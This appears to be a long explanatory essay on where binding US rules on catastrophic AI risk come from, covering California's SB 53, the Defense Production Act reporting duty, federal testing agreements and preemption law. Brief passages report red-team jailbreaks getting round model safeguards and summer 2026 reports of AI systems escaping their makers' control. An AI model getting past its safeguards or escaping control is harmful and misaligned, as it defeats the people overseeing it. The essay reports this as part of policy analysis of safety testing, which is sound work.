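# States or Washington: where binding US rules on catastrophic AI risk have come from since 2023

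## What makes a rule binding, and who can make one

Since 2023 the White House, federal agencies, Congress, state legislatures and the European Union have each tried to regulate the risk that the most capable AI models could cause, or help someone cause, harm on a mass scale. The US attempts have taken very different legal forms, including a presidential order, agreements between companies and a federal agency, and state statutes. By late November 2026 Congress had not passed a general statute on this risk. Whether the states have become the main source of US rules on it, and whether they became so by default, depends partly on what happened and partly on what one counts as a rule.

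### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

Most US rules in this area apply to *frontier models*, which are general-purpose AI models trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as drafting a contract, writing software and answering questions about virology. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its output, and the threshold counts the total operations this takes. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need to run without a break for about 116 days to reach it. Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War*, a law firm's alert to clients, incorrectly gives the threshold as a speed, in operations per second.

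Regulators use computing power because developers can roughly estimate it before a training run starts, whereas nobody can measure the danger of a model that does not exist yet. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks training compute, calls it a useful proxy for capability, since models trained with more of it tend to do better on standard tests. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) reported in February 2025 that no known model had crossed 10^26, so officials had been drafting rules for models that were still hypothetical. Two months later, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cited estimates that two publicly available models had crossed that threshold and forecast that between 45 and 148 would by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. A fixed threshold may therefore cover a couple of models in one year and dozens three years later. Because compute is only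 a rough proxy, the threshold can also miss a dangerous model that falls just short of it.

Many rules also depend on a company's size. A *large frontier developer* is a company that trains a frontier model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in annual revenue. The heaviest duties usually apply only to these companies.

*Catastrophic risk* is the risk that a model contributes to mass casualties or very large damage, and each law sets its own thresholds. SB 53, the frontier AI statute that California enacted in September 2025, has a fairly typical definition, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give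 expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act with no meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A fall in share prices does not count as damage, and a risk does not count if it comes from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. Biased hiring software and invented legal citations fall outside this definition, so a state can pass many AI laws without passing one on catastrophic risk.

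### Four questions to ask of a rule

A *binding obligation* is a duty that is in force and that a named authority can enforce with a legal penalty. Politicians and companies also announce many "rules" for AI that don't oblige anyone to do anything.

- Is there a legal duty? The text has to require or forbid something. California's act merely encourages developers to report incidents that involve models below the threshold, and encouragement fails here.
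- Whom does it cover? The answer may be a class of companies, one named company, or only federal officials.
- What is the penalty, and who can seek it?
- Is it in force? A statute may have a later start date, a court may block it, and a new president may revoke an order.

Some legal duties carry no penalty, and others are replaced before they take effect. SB 53 requires every frontier developer, large or small, to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, but the civil penalty in the same chapter applies only to large frontier developers. The Attorney General therefore cannot seek a penalty under that chapter against a small developer that breaks the law by publishing nothing. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which dealt mainly with algorithmic discrimination, was due to take effect in June 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*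 (2026) recounts that Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement built around notices on May 14 of that year, before the original duties had bound anyone.

A promise made under threat is harder to classify. Suppose a senior official privately tells a developer that it can either submit its next model for government testing or expect an order restricting its exports, and the company signs a testing agreement the same week. The agreement is voluntary in law, even if the company has little practical choice, because no law requires the testing and breaking the agreement carries no penalty of its own. That would change if the parties put the promise into an enforceable contract or a court settlement, since a judge could then hold the company to it. Otherwise, the binding act would be the export order, if it ever came. The four questions apply to that order too, because the threat is empty if the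 official has no power to issue it.

Some legal scholars would give such promises more weight. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, observes that ethical principles for AI exert pressure without formal authority, and he wonders whether they become a kind of soft law once everyone repeats them. They may, but he also thinks that governance which relies on voluntary adherence is fragile. A new official can stop asking for it, or a new chief executive can stop complying, without breaking any law.

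The other hard case is a law that only makes a company keep its own published promises. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and "comply with" a safety framework, which describes how the company identifies and manages catastrophic risks. The act lists ten topics that the framework must address and leaves the substance to the company. It does not set a maximum level of risk or forbid the release of a model that exceeds one. The company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. One could fairly object that this is still a voluntary commitment with publication requirements added.

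The act nonetheless passes the test. It was in force by early 2026, and a large developer that ignores its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* describes the statute as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into something that the public can monitor and enforce. Its weakness is that developers write their own frameworks. Cautious companies will set themselves stricter rules than careless ones, so the act may bind most tightly the companies that needed it least. The maximum penalty per violation is also small, at 0.2% of the annual revenue that makes a developer "large".

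### Who can bind whom

Congress can bind private companies by statute, within the powers that the Constitution lists. The most important of these here is the power to regulate commerce among the states. Congress has less freedom to give orders to state governments. The Congressional Research Service's nonpartisan briefing *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) notes that federal laws that command states, instead of regulating private actors, may conflict with the doctrine against "commandeering" them.

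A president can direct federal officials but needs authority from the Constitution or a statute to impose a duty on a private company. The Supreme Court applied this rule in 1952 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, when it held that President Truman had no such authority to seize the country's steel mills. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to require reports from AI developers between 2023 and 2025. Federal agencies likewise have only the powers that Congress has given them.

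The same limit applies when a president wants to remove rules. President Trump's Executive Order 14365, of December 11, 2025, targets state AI laws, but its commands apply to federal officials. It directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge those laws in court. It repealed none of them, since executive orders do not displace state law on their own, as Manatt stresses. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The obstacle to that provision is *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), in which the Supreme Court held that Congress could not threaten states' existing Medicaid funds to make them expand the program. Taking away money that states already count on looks more like coercion than an offer, though how far that reasoning protects a state's broadband grant is debatable.

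States hold a general authority to protect the health, safety and welfare of their residents, which lawyers call the *police power* and which the federal government lacks. A state legislature can therefore pass a law on catastrophic AI risk without pointing to a clause of the US Constitution that permits it. A court can still block the law if federal law displaces it, if it burdens commerce outside the state too heavily, or if it violates individual rights such as free speech.

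### When federal law displaces state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", so it can displace state law, which is called *preemption*. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes 2023), a primer for members of Congress, explains how courts decide when it does. In *express preemption*, Congress writes into a statute that it displaces state law. Otherwise, judges have to infer preemption. They may find *field preemption*, where federal regulation is so pervasive that it leaves the states no room, as the Supreme Court has held for nuclear safety. Or they may find *conflict preemption*, where a company cannot obey both laws at once or the state law is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to do.

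Judges differ over how broadly to read "obstacle." They sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' police powers, but Adkins and colleagues show that the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently. A 2016 decision suggested that the presumption does not apply where Congress has written an express preemption clause. Congress has enacted no general statute on frontier AI that a state law could conflict with, so a federal challenger has to base its claim of conflict on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

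If Congress acts, whether stricter state laws survive will depend on whether it sets a floor or a ceiling. Duke University (2022) defines *floor preemption* as a set of minimum requirements with a clause that saves stricter state laws. *Ceiling preemption* displaces those laws as well. For example, California generally gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York's RAISE Act gives 72 hours, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS. If Congress chose seven days as a floor, the federal deadline would displace California's but leave New York's in place. As a ceiling, it would displace both, and developers in New York would have more time than the RAISE Act gives them.

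Many provisions are harder to rank than deadlines. One state might cover fewer companies but require more of each, and somebody would have to decide whether its law is "more protective." Broadband Breakfast raises this difficulty about the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill would bar new substantive state obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which is close to a ceiling on those subjects. In November 2026 Trahan proposed a floor instead. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not signed on to her changes.

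Congress can block state rules without setting a federal rule of its own. A provision in a 2025 budget bill would have done this by stopping states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. States can also preempt local rules. California's SB 53 overrides any city or county rule adopted on or after January 1, 2025 that governs how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

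### State laws with effects in other states

Courts read the Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over interstate commerce, as also limiting what a state can do to trade beyond its borders. This unwritten limit is called the *dormant Commerce Clause* because it applies even when Congress has passed no law. Courts generally strike down state laws that favor local businesses over outsiders. A law that treats both alike faces a more lenient test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) and stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" in relation to the local benefits. Some older decisions also seemed to forbid laws whose practical effect was to control conduct in other states.

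The leading modern case is the Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), a challenge to California's Proposition 12. That law bans the sale in California of pork from breeding pigs kept in stalls too small for them to lie down, stand up or turn around, or from those pigs' offspring. California imports most of its pork, so farmers elsewhere expected to bear most of the cost, and they sued. They asked for an "almost per se" rule against state laws that control commerce outside the state. All nine justices refused. Many ordinary state laws change behavior elsewhere, and the proposed rule would have put them all in doubt.

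On the *Pike* test the justices split, in a way that matters for anyone who wants to challenge a state AI law:

| Justices | Did the farmers plausibly allege a substantial burden? | Could a court weigh it against the benefits here? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Send the case back |
| Barrett | Yes | No | Uphold the ruling for California |
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Uphold the ruling for California |
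| Sotomayor, Kagan | No | Yes | Uphold the ruling for California |

Five justices saw a substantial burden and six thought courts could weigh such a burden against a law's benefits, but only four held both views, so Proposition 12 survived. The *Pike* balancing test also remains in place. The Congressional Research Service expects that future challengers will have to allege some form of discrimination before a court will apply it.

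State AI laws start from a decent position under this case law. Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* finds that none of the significant ones treats in-state and out-of-state companies differently, which leaves challengers to argue that the laws unduly burden interstate commerce. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, makes that argument in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, contending that recent state proposals would cost the rest of the country substantially more than they would benefit the states that pass them. R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* adds that AI is tied to interstate commerce in a way that pork is not.

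The comparison with pork has some merit, but it is imperfect. Justice Gorsuch pointed out that farmers could keep a separate, compliant herd for California. A developer can hardly train a separate Californian model. Proposition 12 also governed only meat sold in the state, while SB 53 defines a frontier developer by what it has trained, regardless of whether it sells in California. However, SB 53 mostly requires developers to write, publish and report, which is cheap compared with rebuilding barns, and the same document can serve every state. Manatt considers the *Pike* test so dependent on facts that it often favors states, particularly when they can present a law as a public safety measure. A transparency statute therefore looks fairly secure, but a state law that dictated how companies train their models would be more vulnerable to challenge. The justices left open what happens when two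 states impose contradictory requirements, which no developer could satisfy by following the stricter one.

### "Main venue" and "by default"

A *venue* is the government body that makes a rule: a state legislature, Congress, a federal agency, the White House or the European Union. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* calls California the lead regulator, but "lead" can mean several things and can be judged by at least four measures.

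*Generality* is whether a rule applies to everyone who meets a description or only to a company that an official has named. *Legal force* is how well the rule does on the four questions above, including how much the penalty would hurt. The *number of developers covered* differs from generality, because a general rule may fit only a handful of companies. *Effect on conduct* is what developers do differently because of the rule, and it is the hardest to establish. The California legislature found in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so a framework on a company's website is weak evidence that the company published it because of the statute.

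The same action can rate high on one measure and low on another. An order against one company may have great force but no generality, while a voluntary agreement may change behavior at several companies without having any force. If one venue leads on all four measures, it is the main venue however one weighs them. Otherwise, anyone who names a main venue has to say which measure they care about most.

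"By default" is just as ambiguous, and people use it for three separate claims. One is that the states acted because of federal inaction. Brookings takes this view of California, describing it as acting "in the absence of federal action". Evidence for this would be state legislators who waited for Congress or said they would have preferred a federal law.

Another claim, *withdrawal*, is that federal rules existed, Washington removed them, and the state rules remained. This is true only if a federal duty was binding while it lasted, since ending a voluntary arrangement removes no rule. It could be true even if the states had been working on their own laws all along, without intending to fill a gap.

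The last claim, about *design*, is that nobody chose the states on purpose. The evidence for or against it is what advocates, funders and legislators intended, and the answer may differ from the answers on the other two claims. If an advocate tried Congress, gave up, and then carefully chose Sacramento, that would be evidence both that Washington's inaction drove the shift and that somebody chose the states deliberately.

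## The Defense Production Act reporting duty, 2023 to 2025

Washington's first attempt to put a binding duty on frontier developers rested on the Defense Production Act, which President Truman signed in 1950 so that the government could make private industry produce what the military needed. The act's best-known powers let a president move defense orders to the front of a manufacturer's queue or pay for new factories. For AI developers, President Biden instead used section 705, which lets a president collect information.

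Section 705 of the Defense Production Act (*Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code) lets the president require reports and records from "any person", "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as far as he thinks necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that this power covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. The Commerce Department uses it to survey manufacturers, usually on topics such as employment, supply chains and production.

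Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies to report. The order did not itself impose that duty on any company, so the duty depended on what Commerce did next.

### What developers had to report

The order applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, *dual-use foundation models*. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (internal numbers). They must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model with safeguards against such uses still meets the definition.

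Commerce had to require three kinds of information from these companies:

- Training: what the company was training or planned to train, and how it protected that process from sophisticated attackers.
- Model weights: who owned and held the finished model's parameters, and how they guarded them. Someone who copies the weights has the model.
- Red-team results: how the model performed when testers deliberately tried to make it do dangerous things, and what the company had done in response.

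Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and total computing power, whether or not they trained models themselves.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce agency that soon housed the new AI Safety Institute, was supposed to write guidance on red-team testing. Until it did, companies had to report test results only if they had run tests on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, or a model's ability to copy itself.

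The order left the technical thresholds to Commerce but set interim ones. In September 2024 Commerce proposed changing some of them.

| | Order of October 2023 | Commerce's proposal of September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Most models | More than 10^26 operations in training | The same |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Computing clusters | Capacity of 10^20 operations a second, in one data center, with links faster than 100 gigabits a second | Capacity above 10^20 operations a second, with links faster than 300 gigabits a second, at one site or several |

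The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one, presumably because a model that handles only DNA or protein sequences can help design a pathogen even if it is far smaller than a chatbot. A cluster sustaining 10^20 operations a second would pass the biological threshold in about 17 minutes and the general one in about 12 days.

Suppose a developer plans to train a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the reporting threshold. Its cluster is in one data center and has a theoretical maximum of 1.5 × 10^20 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, the run will take about 39 days. The company would have to report the cluster, the planned run and its security measures, and later who held the weights. If testers found that the model could guide a novice through part of making a biological weapon, the company would have to report that and any fix. It could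 still release the model, because Section 4.2 did not require a passing score, a waiting period or the government's permission.

The drafting left a gap. The duty extended to planned training, but the interim threshold covered any model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Our developer might have argued that it owed no report on the model until the run was half finished.

### One survey and an unfinished rule

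On January 26, 2024, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. The same day, Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) reported that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had told a Stanford audience that the administration was preparing to use the Act this way. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) stated that agencies had used the Act to "compel" developers to report vital information, especially safety test results.

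Very little is public about the answers. Section 705 forbids the government to publish information that a company asks it to keep confidential, unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defense. Willfully breaking that rule is a crime. Commerce confirmed in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that companies had completed the survey, but it did not name them there or describe what they had reported. Before the survey went out, Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) had named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google as companies that would have to disclose. That list is a reasonable guess about who received the survey, but it is not evidence of what anyone filed.

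Companies may have had few reports to file. In September 2024 Commerce estimated that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded the thresholds, and said the model threshold was higher than all or virtually all models in use. This seems inconsistent with the White House's early publicity. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* quotes a press report in which a White House spokesperson promised that the mandate would be enforceable and would apply to "all future commercial AI models in the US". For most of 2024 the useful information was probably about clusters and planned training runs, since hardly any finished models had to be reported.

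The proposed rule, dated September 11, 2024, would have turned the single survey into a permanent quarterly requirement. Each quarter, companies would have had to notify Commerce of any covered training run or cluster acquisition planned for the next six months. If our developer planned to start its run in August, it would have had to report the run in its April 15 notification. Commerce would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete filing and seven days to reply to any follow-up. The company would have had to keep filing each quarter until it had reported seven quarters in a row with no covered activity. Commerce estimated the total burden on new respondents at 5,000 hours a year, or roughly 330 hours each if there were 15.

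The proposal also specified that one multiplication followed by one addition counts as two operations. If our developer had counted each pair as one, its run would have totaled exactly 10^26 operations and the duty would not have applied, because the threshold was *more than* 10^26.

Commerce took comments until October 11, 2024, and appears never to have finished the rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists the rule as proposed but not final. That entry is based on a copy from November 2024, so it is weak evidence of what happened in the last weeks of the Biden administration. A final rule is unlikely because the proposal cited Biden's order as part of its authority, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

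### Whether the Act reaches AI safety

The legal objection was that Biden had used a statute about supplies to regulate safety. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, notes that section 705 lets the president collect only the information he needs to administer the Act. The Act's purpose is to make sure that critical goods and services are available for the national defense, which Congress defined with a list that includes military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. Mehra argues that broad concerns about the ethics and misuse of AI fall outside that definition.

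Mehra also argues that earlier presidents mostly used the Act to address tangible shortages, from minerals in the 1950s to ventilators in 2020, and that AI is not in short supply. Counterexamples include Trump's order to keep meat-processing plants open and Biden's to speed up baby formula production, but she thinks those were unlawful as well.

She expects a court might apply the *major questions doctrine*, under which judges hesitate to find that Congress delegated a decision of great economic or political significance. The court might also follow an appeals court decision about a different statute, *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, which she reads as requiring a clear "nexus" between a president's order and the purposes of the law it relies on.

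Commerce explained the government's reasoning in the Federal Register when it proposed the quarterly reporting rule. It said that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already built AI into their products, so the government needed to know which companies could supply more capable models. The government also needed safety results because the armed forces could not rely on a model that behaved unpredictably, and because an adversary might use the same model to develop weapons. On this theory, a red-team result is information about both the quality of a defense supply and a threat the defense industry must prepare for.

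Others also thought the Act could be used this way. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, finds that the Act contains many separate authorities, some potentially broad. The Center for American Progress' *The White House Chapter* lists the Act among the powers a president could use on AI. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* ranks it with export controls among the more promising existing authorities, but concludes that a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation.

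The objection that the country was at peace is the weakest, because the Act is expressly meant to meet defense needs in peacetime too, as Mehra acknowledges. Her argument about purpose is better, but much of her evidence, including the passages on labeling AI content, discrimination and displaced workers, comes from the order's opening sections. Section 4.2 concerns stolen weights, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it directly invokes the national defense. Mehra also accepts that section 705 is broadly worded. She thinks courts would probably defer to an order that made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries, which describes a fair amount of what Biden's order did.

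The government's case was probably strongest for the 2024 survey, which closely resembles the industry studies that Congress approved in 2003. Quarterly reporting with no end date would have been harder to defend as a "study". Making companies wait for approval before releasing a model would have been harder still, since section 705 only authorizes gathering information. No court ruled on the question before the order ended, and it remains unresolved. Lawfare later shortlisted three statutes that might let a president make AI companies submit models for vetting, and dismissed two fairly quickly, leaving the Defense Production Act.

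### Why one signature was enough

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) includes it in a list of 78 revoked actions and gives no reason specific to AI. Three days later, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) gave a reason, describing existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation. It directed officials to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that obstructed the new policy.

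Section 705 of the Defense Production Act allows the president to collect this information but does not require it. The new president was therefore able to end the reporting duty with one signature, without a vote in Congress or a court ruling.

A final quarterly reporting rule would have taken longer to repeal, but companies might still have been able to stop reporting well before Commerce finished repealing it. Executive Order 14179 directed agencies that could not cancel an action immediately to grant every available exemption in the meantime.

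Trump did notify Congress of the revocation in March 2025, but the notice was unrelated to the Defense Production Act. In his letter, which the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) reproduces, he said that a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, declared in 2015, remained in effect. Biden's order had relied on that emergency to propose that cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models, but not to impose the developers' reporting duty.

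Trump also left in place the 2012 order that Commerce cited as its authority for these surveys. It is not among the 78 revocations, so a later administration could survey AI developers again without asking Congress. The Trump administration has since chosen a softer approach. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the cybersecurity provisions of Trump's 2026 Executive Order 14409 aim to expand voluntary oversight of advanced models but do not require licensing.

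### The duty on the four questions

At least the companies that received the January 2024 survey had a legal duty to report. It is less clear whether other developers did, because the order instructed the Secretary of Commerce, and the rule that would have bound every company above the thresholds remained a proposal. The duty applied to companies based on their computing power, but in practice Commerce decided which ones to ask.

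A person who willfully fails to comply with section 705 faces up to a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both, and the government can also ask a federal court to order compliance. The maximum fine is a hundredth of the maximum under California's SB 53 and would be trivial for a large developer. Prison might have worried its executives more, although prosecutors would have had to prove they acted willfully.

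The duty was in force for at most 360 days, from the survey to the revocation, so Washington did withdraw a binding federal rule. The rule only required a few companies, probably no more than 15, to give the government information in confidence, and it never limited what they could build or release.

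## Voluntary testing agreements with the federal government

On July 21, 2023, three months before President Biden signed the order behind the reporting duty, his White House obtained eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Among other things, the companies agreed to have both their own staff and outsiders red-team new models before release, share information about risks with governments and one another, protect model weights, and report publicly on what their models could do. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

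The commitments covered only models more powerful than those already on the market, and the companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations on much the same subjects took effect. The commitments set no score that a model had to reach before release, and no official was responsible for checking whether companies complied.

In November 2023 the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute, a part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that would give the government its own staff to do some testing. On August 29, 2024, the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company agreed to give it access to major new models before and after public release and to work with it on ways to measure risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

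### What an agreement provides

The main benefit to the government is early access, often to a version of the model that customers never get. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, its safeguards are working, but testers also need to know what it could explain if someone got around them. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* notes that developers frequently hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards for this reason. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part, and the newer agreements allow testing in classified settings, which presumably helps with weapons questions whose correct answers are secret.

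Two early reports show what the tests involved. In November 2024 the American and British institutes reported on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers got around the model's safeguards in most cases by using publicly known *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written for that purpose. In December the institutes reported on OpenAI's o1. In the American team's tests, it solved 45% of 40 public hacking exercises, compared with 35% for the best of the older models used for comparison. It also solved three cryptography problems that none of the older models had solved. Both institutes described their findings as preliminary.

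Government testers evaluated both models before release, but the results became public only afterward. The report on Anthropic's model appeared four weeks after its release, and the report on OpenAI's o1 about two weeks after. If a model did badly, the developer received feedback and decided what to do with it. NIST describes the purpose as "driving voluntary product improvements".

A company that declines to sign an agreement faces no legal penalty. Government testers can still try its models after release, as any customer can, though with the safeguards switched on. If the developer publishes a model's weights, testers don't need the developer's cooperation. In September 2025 they published a comparison of three downloaded models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. One of the DeepSeek models, R1-0528, had by then been available for anyone to download for four months.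 When testers used a common jailbreak, it complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

### A new name and an uncertain institution

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that officials had used regulation "under the guise of national security". CAISI kept the voluntary agreements and became the industry's main government contact for testing. Lutnick told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to assess foreign models, and to help protect American companies from burdensome regulation abroad. The work on catastrophic risk changed less than the new name suggests, because the institute had been testing for cyber and biological dangers from the start.

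The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic survived the change of president, but the legally binding reporting duty did not. CAISI later renegotiated its existing partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions and Trump's AI Action Plan. On May 5, 2026, it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that had not been released.

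Within a week, the Commerce Department had removed details of the new agreements from its website. Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) that the link led to an error page on May 11 and later redirected to CAISI's site. The page had described a pre-release review for cyberattack vulnerabilities, military misuse and other national security flaws, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI*. The deletion makes it harder for outsiders to find out what the companies promised, though it does not cancel the agreements.

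The government hired and fired one CAISI director within days in April 2026, and his replacement resigned after a few months, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026). The head of NIST has filled in since then. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no statutory basis, although bills in Congress would give it one. It stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

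By November CAISI had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political appointees or the industry could influence CAISI's findings. Others think being closer to the president might bring it more money and prominence, which is plausible because it has little of either.

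### Mythos Preview and the order of June 2026

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, changed what the White House wanted from testing. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software, which can help a program's owner repair them or a criminal break in. According to CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look*, Anthropic first gave it to selected partners so they could strengthen their defenses before the technology spread. The House Republican Policy Committee's briefing on the executive order that followed, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), warned of AI that could find unknown vulnerabilities, write working attacks and carry out complex operations with minimal human help.

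Anthropic had in effect decided which organizations could start repairing their systems first. The government had an obvious interest in being one of them and in helping to choose the others.

The administration first considered a much stricter policy. In early May, National Law Review noted reports of a plan to require government clearance before companies released certain frontier models. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, compared it to the Food and Drug Administration's review of new drugs. Later that month, the White House had a draft order ready and AI executives invited to the signing, but Trump postponed it, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

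The order Trump signed on June 2 was nearly identical to the postponed draft, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable differences. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other partners received it, and the signed order cut this to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14. The signed order also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials who must be consulted.

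The text of Executive Order 14409, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the following process:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials.
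3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it gives the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who use the model to strengthen critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days of government access come before the release to partners, although many summaries describe it as access before public release. If a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and software companies on September 1 and to everyone else on October 1, the government could have it from August 2, 60 days before the public.

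The benchmark also differs from the 10^26 threshold in most US rules because a developer can count its own computing operations but has to ask the government whether this order covers its model. A capability test measures the danger more directly than compute does. There is a decent reason to keep the test secret, since publishing it would show attackers which operations the NSA worries about, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials treat two companies alike. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order, however much computing power went into it. Testing that model would be left to CAISI's own agreements.

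Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Officials therefore cannot use the testing framework as a licensing system, but Congress could still create one, and the government could still act against a developer under other powers. Two Anthropic models were shut down that same month after federal intervention.

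### A framework that outsiders cannot read

Officials finished the detailed framework by the August 1 deadline. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the White House briefing. Companies at the briefing agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), but the administration did not plan to publish the framework. Semafor said companies left out of the briefing could face a complicated choice about whether to join.

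Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) observed that the order required a classified benchmark but did not classify the framework. The framework was supposed to cover matters such as confidentiality, intellectual property and the choice of trusted partners. Axios' follow-up, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), found it unclear whether those partners could include foreign governments.

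The framework was still unpublished in September. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review or say whether a company had taken part. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, urged the White House to publish the framework. Others sued federal agencies over the secrecy, as Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

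### The accord of September 2026

After a summer of reports about AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump signed a broader agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on September 29, 2026, with executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. Microsoft, which had agreed to CAISI testing in May, did not sign.

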